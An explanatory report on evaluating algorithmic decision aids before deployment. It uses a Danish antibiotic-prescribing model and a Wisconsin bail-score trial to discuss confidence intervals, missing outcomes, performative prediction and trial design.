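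Updating would be harder in practice than in the simulation. Analysts choose new cut-offs by comparing the rule with what doctors decided for every patient. Once the rule is in force, it makes about 47 percent of the decisions, and nobody knows what doctors would have done in those cases. A health service could solve this by leaving a random tenth of patients entirely to their doctors, which would give analysts about 2,700 patients a year at the 2012 volume.

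### Patients without a laboratory test

The Danish results come from patients whose doctor sent a urine sample to the laboratory, but a ministry might want to use the rule for everyone with a suspected infection. Ribers and Ullrich compared tested patients who received a prescription with everyone who received one for a urinary infection. The tested patients were 49 years old on average and 15 percent had a migration background, compared with 56 years and 11 percent for the whole group.

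The age difference matters because the delegation rule reduced prescribing by 28.7 percent among patients under 48 and raised it by 10.7 percent among older patients. In the study, 52 percent of prescriptions went to patients aged 48 or over. If that share were 60 percent and the rule worked the same way within each age group, prescribing would fall by about 5.1 percent instead of 8.1 percent, and treated infections would rise by about 2.6 percent.

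The delegation study also applied the model to a random sample of the population on a day when they had no consultation. Only 1 percent had a predicted risk above the upper cut-off, compared with 5.6 percent of tested patients without an infection. This is reassuring about the model's predictions for healthy people, but they are not the patients who would come to the clinic. Like the earlier comparison of untested patients, this check also relies on predicted risk. A model trained on tested patients could rank untested ones badly, as the ECG models did, and still give them plausible risks.

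To check the model on patients whom doctors would not normally test, clinics could send samples from a random selection of them to a laboratory. A thousand samples would show the infection rate to within about three percentage points and whether the model ranks these patients correctly.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

The 95 percent confidence interval for the delegation rule's effect on prescribing runs from −8.9 to −7.4 percent. Ribers and Ullrich calculated it with a bootstrap. They drew 100 random samples from the existing consultations and recalculated the effect in each, keeping the predictions and cut-offs the same. The interval therefore shows how much the effect might vary with different patients if the ministry already had this model and these cut-offs. It doesn't include the variation from training the model or choosing the cut-offs.

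These omissions are large enough to matter. The yearly cut-offs reduced prescribing by 5.0 percent in 2012, which is outside that year's interval for the hindsight result, a reduction of 7.4 to 9.8 percent. The 7.0 percent reduction with the simpler LASSO algorithm is also outside the published interval for the two years.

In the study with the model of doctors' choices, Ribers and Ullrich re-estimated every doctor's skill and preferences in each of 1,000 samples. But they again held the predictions fixed, because retraining the algorithm each time would have taken too much computing.

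A reviewer should ask the analysts to repeat the whole procedure at least a few dozen times, each time retraining the model, choosing cut-offs on early data and measuring the results on later data. The analysts should resample whole clinics instead of separate patients, because one doctor's habits affect all of that doctor's patients. Two hundred patients of one doctor therefore provide less information about Danish prescribing than two hundred patients of different doctors. Resampling clinics would widen the uncertainty interval, but even the wider interval would not cover untested patients or changes in behaviour.

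### Two versions of the same study

The table gives confidence intervals in brackets for the effect of prediction alone on prescribing. These intervals don't account for possible errors in the model of doctors' choices, and that model changed between the 2020 and 2023 versions of the Danish study.

| | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference weight | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Prediction alone: prescriptions | −25.4% (−26.1 to −23.1) | +3.5% (3.1 to 4.0) |
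| Prediction alone: treated infections | −13.1% | +8.3% |
| Prediction alone: overprescribing | −44.5% | −3.9% |
| Threshold rule: prescriptions | −10.0% | −8.9% |

Both intervals for prediction alone are narrow, but they are 26 percentage points apart. In the 2020 version, giving doctors predictions improves on the status quo only if β is above about 0.31, while in the 2023 version it improves on it at any β between 0 and 1. A ministry with a β of 0.2 would therefore have rejected the policy using the 2020 version and accepted it using the 2023 version.

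One change in the model probably explains much of the reversal. In the 2020 version, Ribers and Ullrich assumed that doctors combine their impression of the patient's record with the examination, but ignore how common infection is among their patients. Under this assumption, a doctor who doesn't use records takes the examination at face value. Suppose this doctor has the average weight and examination noise from that version, and sees a patient with a 37 percent risk. If the examination points slightly towards infection, the doctor might put the probability at 59 percent and prescribe. Seeing the prediction would lower the estimate to about 42 percent, and the doctor would wait.

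In the 2023 version, the same doctor already knows that about 38 percent of tested patients have an infection. A prediction of 37 percent would tell the doctor almost nothing new about this patient, so prescribing would hardly change. But the 2023 version also describes the examination differently, adjusts the predictions to each clinic, and uses fewer clinics, so readers cannot tell from the published results how much each change contributed. Analysts should change such assumptions one at a time and publish the results, including the ones they don't prefer.

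The threshold rule's effect barely changed between the 2020 and 2023 versions. Another finding was also similar in both, although unlike that effect it depends on the model of prescribing choices. When incentives alone reduced prescribing, about 49 percent of the avoided prescriptions would have gone to infected patients in the 2020 version and 43 percent in the 2023 version. A ministry can rely on this finding much more than on either version's forecast of how predictions alone would change prescribing.

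### How behaviour and data change after deployment

A forecast that is right at first can become wrong as people adapt. Ribers and Ullrich suggest that doctors under the delegation rule might send fewer samples to the laboratory to keep control of the decision, or more samples to avoid careful examinations. They might also examine patients more closely when the decision is their own. The simulation doesn't account for these changes because it keeps each doctor's past decisions in the middle range of risk.

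The delegation rule would also change the patient's record. Recent antibiotic prescriptions are among the Danish model's most important inputs, and in the past data each one reflected a doctor's judgement. Under the rule, some prescriptions would come from the model itself, and a later version could incorrectly use them as evidence that a doctor had suspected infection.

A prediction is performative when using it changes the cases or outcomes it is meant to predict. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the model on the newest data. If people respond only mildly to each new model, and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, this process settles on a model that is best for the population that results from using it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that this guarantee can fail when the model's decisions also determine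 which outcomes are recorded.

Their proof uses an extreme case, which a lending example can illustrate. Suppose nine in ten applicants are of type A and one in ten is of type B, and all of them would repay a loan. The lender's model can treat the types alike or favour type B, but it cannot favour type A. With complete data, the best model treats them alike. But a lender that starts with a slight preference for type B lends only to that type and sees every loan repaid. Retraining on those loans then gives the model the strongest preference for type B that it can have, even though the applicants have not changed.

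To remedy this, Valdrighi and colleagues keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume nearly the worst outcome within a plausible range for each. They proved that the result of each retraining then stays within a known distance of what complete data would give, and that this distance shrinks as the range narrows. In a lending experiment, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. Analysts still have to supply the plausible range, for example by using the bounds for hidden outcomes discussed earlier.

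The Danish laboratory results avoid this problem only while doctors keep sending samples. Doctors may see no point in testing patients who have already received an automatic prescription. The newest data would then lack outcomes for the patients the rule treats, and nobody would notice if their infection rate fell. A health service should therefore require samples from at least a random share of these patients.

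### Designing a trial around the weakest assumption

A trial is most useful when it tests the assumption that the simulated gain depends on most and for which past data provide the least evidence. If a policy gives doctors a prediction and lets them decide, the key assumption is that they will use the prediction well. If a rule decides for them, the key assumption is that they will follow it, keep testing patients as before, and take as much care with the cases still left to them. For bail, a court also needs to learn what happens when defendants whom judges would have jailed are released.

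A trial in prescribing could randomly assign which clinics see the prediction, while every clinic keeps sending urine samples to the laboratory. Assigning clinics is better than assigning patients, because a doctor who sees predictions for half of their patients may start to treat the other half differently. Before the trial begins, the analysts should publish two forecasts, one that assumes doctors use the prediction perfectly and one based on doctors' measured responses to it, so that they can check which is closer to the results.

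The size of the trial depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Suppose prediction alone has the effects in the 2023 simulation, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting them with the usual 5 percent significance test. The table gives rough sample sizes for a trial that assigns individual patients.

| Outcome | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Share of infected patients treated at once | 4,000 |
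| Score with β = 0.3 | 7,500 |
| Share of all patients with a prescription | 20,000 |

A trial that assigns clinics rather than individual patients needs more patients, because those at the same clinic share a doctor. Measuring each clinic's prescribing beforehand would recover some of the lost precision. The two Danish laboratories received samples from about 27,000 first consultations in 2012, so a regional trial could detect the effect on treated infections or the score. It would probably be too small to detect the effect on prescribing, which the ministry mainly wants to reduce. The ministry should check whether the trial would be large enough before paying for it.

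### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that deals with hidden outcomes without jailing anyone at random. At a first hearing, the judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

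The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the assessment in each case, and defendants did not know the assignment. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so the researchers call the results interim. They focused on new crimes, which occurred in 25 percent of cases.

The table uses invented results for 100 defendants in each group to show how the trial can compare the judge's errors with and without the score.

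| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 15 | 13 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 53 |
| Cash bail | 30 | 34 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, whichever type of bail they received. If the judge with the score released two fewer of these people, two more must have received cash bail that they did not need. In this example, the score prevents two releases that lead to a new crime and adds two needless demands for cash bail. The total number of errors is unknown, but it stays the same.

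No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, but the researchers could still calculate the score's recommendation for every defendant. When the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome shows which was right. When the judge required cash bail and the score would not have, the outcome under the score's recommendation is unknown, so the researchers calculated bounds. The bounds are fairly narrow because in most disagreements the judge was more lenient than the score.

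| Comparison | Releases followed by a new crime | Needless cash bail | All errors, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Score alone, compared with judge alone | Generally no significant difference | Substantially more | No clear difference overall, but more errors for non-white defendants |

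Comparing the score alone with the judge who saw it gave similar results. The judge agreed with the score in about 5.6 percentage points more cases after seeing it, but this did not reduce errors. The cases in which the judge overruled the score showed no sign that the judge was reliably right to do so.

The data favour the judge over the score if a needless demand for cash bail is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime, which corresponds to a β of about 0.64. At lower weights the evidence is inconclusive, and the researchers found no weight at which the data favoured the score.

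The Wisconsin trial tested the score together with its cut-offs. The score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so some of the needless cash bail may come from a strict cut-off rather than poor ranking. The New York simulation avoided this problem by comparing the algorithm with judges at the same release rate. It also used a much richer model, so the Wisconsin result does not refute it. The Wisconsin researchers also tested an older language model, Llama 3, on the same facts, and it too recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it.

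The researchers also searched for the kinds of cases in which showing the score would help. The best policy showed it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, but this reduced the error rate by just one percentage point. One weakness of the error measure is that it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway.

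### Effects that change with use

The Wisconsin judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, so experience with it could have changed the judge's decisions in the cases without it. An earlier analysis of the trial found no evidence of this but reported that its test might have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

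They recommend estimating four effects. Suppose doctors who have never had a tool treat 60 percent of infected patients immediately. They would treat 62 percent when they first use it and 66 percent after a year of use, but only 57 percent if they then lost it.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +2 points |
| Habituation | Long use with first use | +4 points |
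| Global | Long use with no use | +6 points |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after long use with never having had it | −3 points |

A ministry deciding whether to adopt the tool everywhere needs to know the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that shows each doctor the tool for a random half of patients can misestimate this effect. If using the tool for half of their patients changed doctors as much as using it for all of them, the trial would compare 66 percent with 57 percent. It would measure a gain of nine points, when full adoption would produce a gain of six.

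To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. Some decision makers always have the tool, some never have it, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. A one-year version for clinics might look like this:

| Clinics | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | No tool | No tool | No tool |
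| Start in month 5 | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Start in month 9 | No tool | No tool | Tool |
| Stop after month 4 | Tool | No tool | No tool |
| Stop after month 8 | Tool | Tool | No tool |

In month 5, the immediate effect is the difference between clinics that have just started using the tool and clinics that never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between clinics that have always had the tool and those that have just started. Any loss of skill would appear as a difference between clinics that have just stopped using the tool and those that never had it.

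Dividing clinics into so many groups makes each estimate less precise. The average Danish clinic in the study had only about nine eligible consultations a month, so "first use" would have to mean the first few weeks. A ministry that only wants to know the global effect should put most clinics in the groups that always or never have the tool. The groups that stop using it are worth adding if the ministry fears that doctors will examine patients less carefully once they rely on predictions. The design also depends on the tool staying the same, so the analysts should not retrain it during the trial.

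### Deciding what to do next

Before making a decision, evaluators need to choose what the policy must outperform. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a system that combines a person and an AI only if it does better than either would alone. In all six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, so none of the combined systems met this standard. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the score alone did no better than the judge. A trial that compares only assisted and unassisted people would miss this difference.

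Measuring both alternatives can be expensive, because somebody has to repeat each case without the AI. Khosravi and Huo therefore start with a small pilot and then choose at random which cases to repeat, favouring those that are cheap to repeat and hard to predict. Their method spends more on whichever comparison is harder to settle. If assisted doctors beat unassisted ones by four points and the AI alone by one, and the estimates are equally noisy, the comparison with the AI needs 16 times as many cases. The method suits X-rays and written files better than visits, which a second doctor cannot easily repeat. It can do worse than simpler methods when the two comparisons are about equally hard.

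| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does worse than current decisions at every reasonable weight, or its gain disappears with cut-offs chosen in advance | Stop | Letting the Danish model decide every case, which raised prescribing without treating more infections |
| The result could change sign because of missing outcomes or an assumption that a small study could check | Collect more data | Using the delegation rule for patients without a laboratory test |
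| The gain survives those checks but depends on how people will behave | Run a trial | Showing Danish doctors the predictions |
| A trial has confirmed the gain, or mistakes are mild and outcomes will be known for nearly everyone | Allow limited use | Automatic prescriptions for tested patients at high predicted risk, if β is well below 0.63 |

The ministry has to choose the weight β itself, so disagreement about it is not a reason to collect more data. A court should not run a trial just because the simulated gain is large if bounds show that the missing outcomes could turn that gain into a serious loss. The court could start with a policy that releases nobody new, such as warnings about high-risk defendants, because the estimates for that policy do not rely on the missing outcomes.

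During limited use, the organisation should keep a random share of cases under the old arrangement and stop on a fixed date unless the results justify continuing. It should also decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the policy. Automatic prescribing at high risk is worthwhile only while the additional patients it treats are infected at a rate above β. In the Danish simulation, 63 percent of those additional patients were infected. The organisation could check whether this rate had fallen by using data from the patients randomly left to their doctors' decisions.
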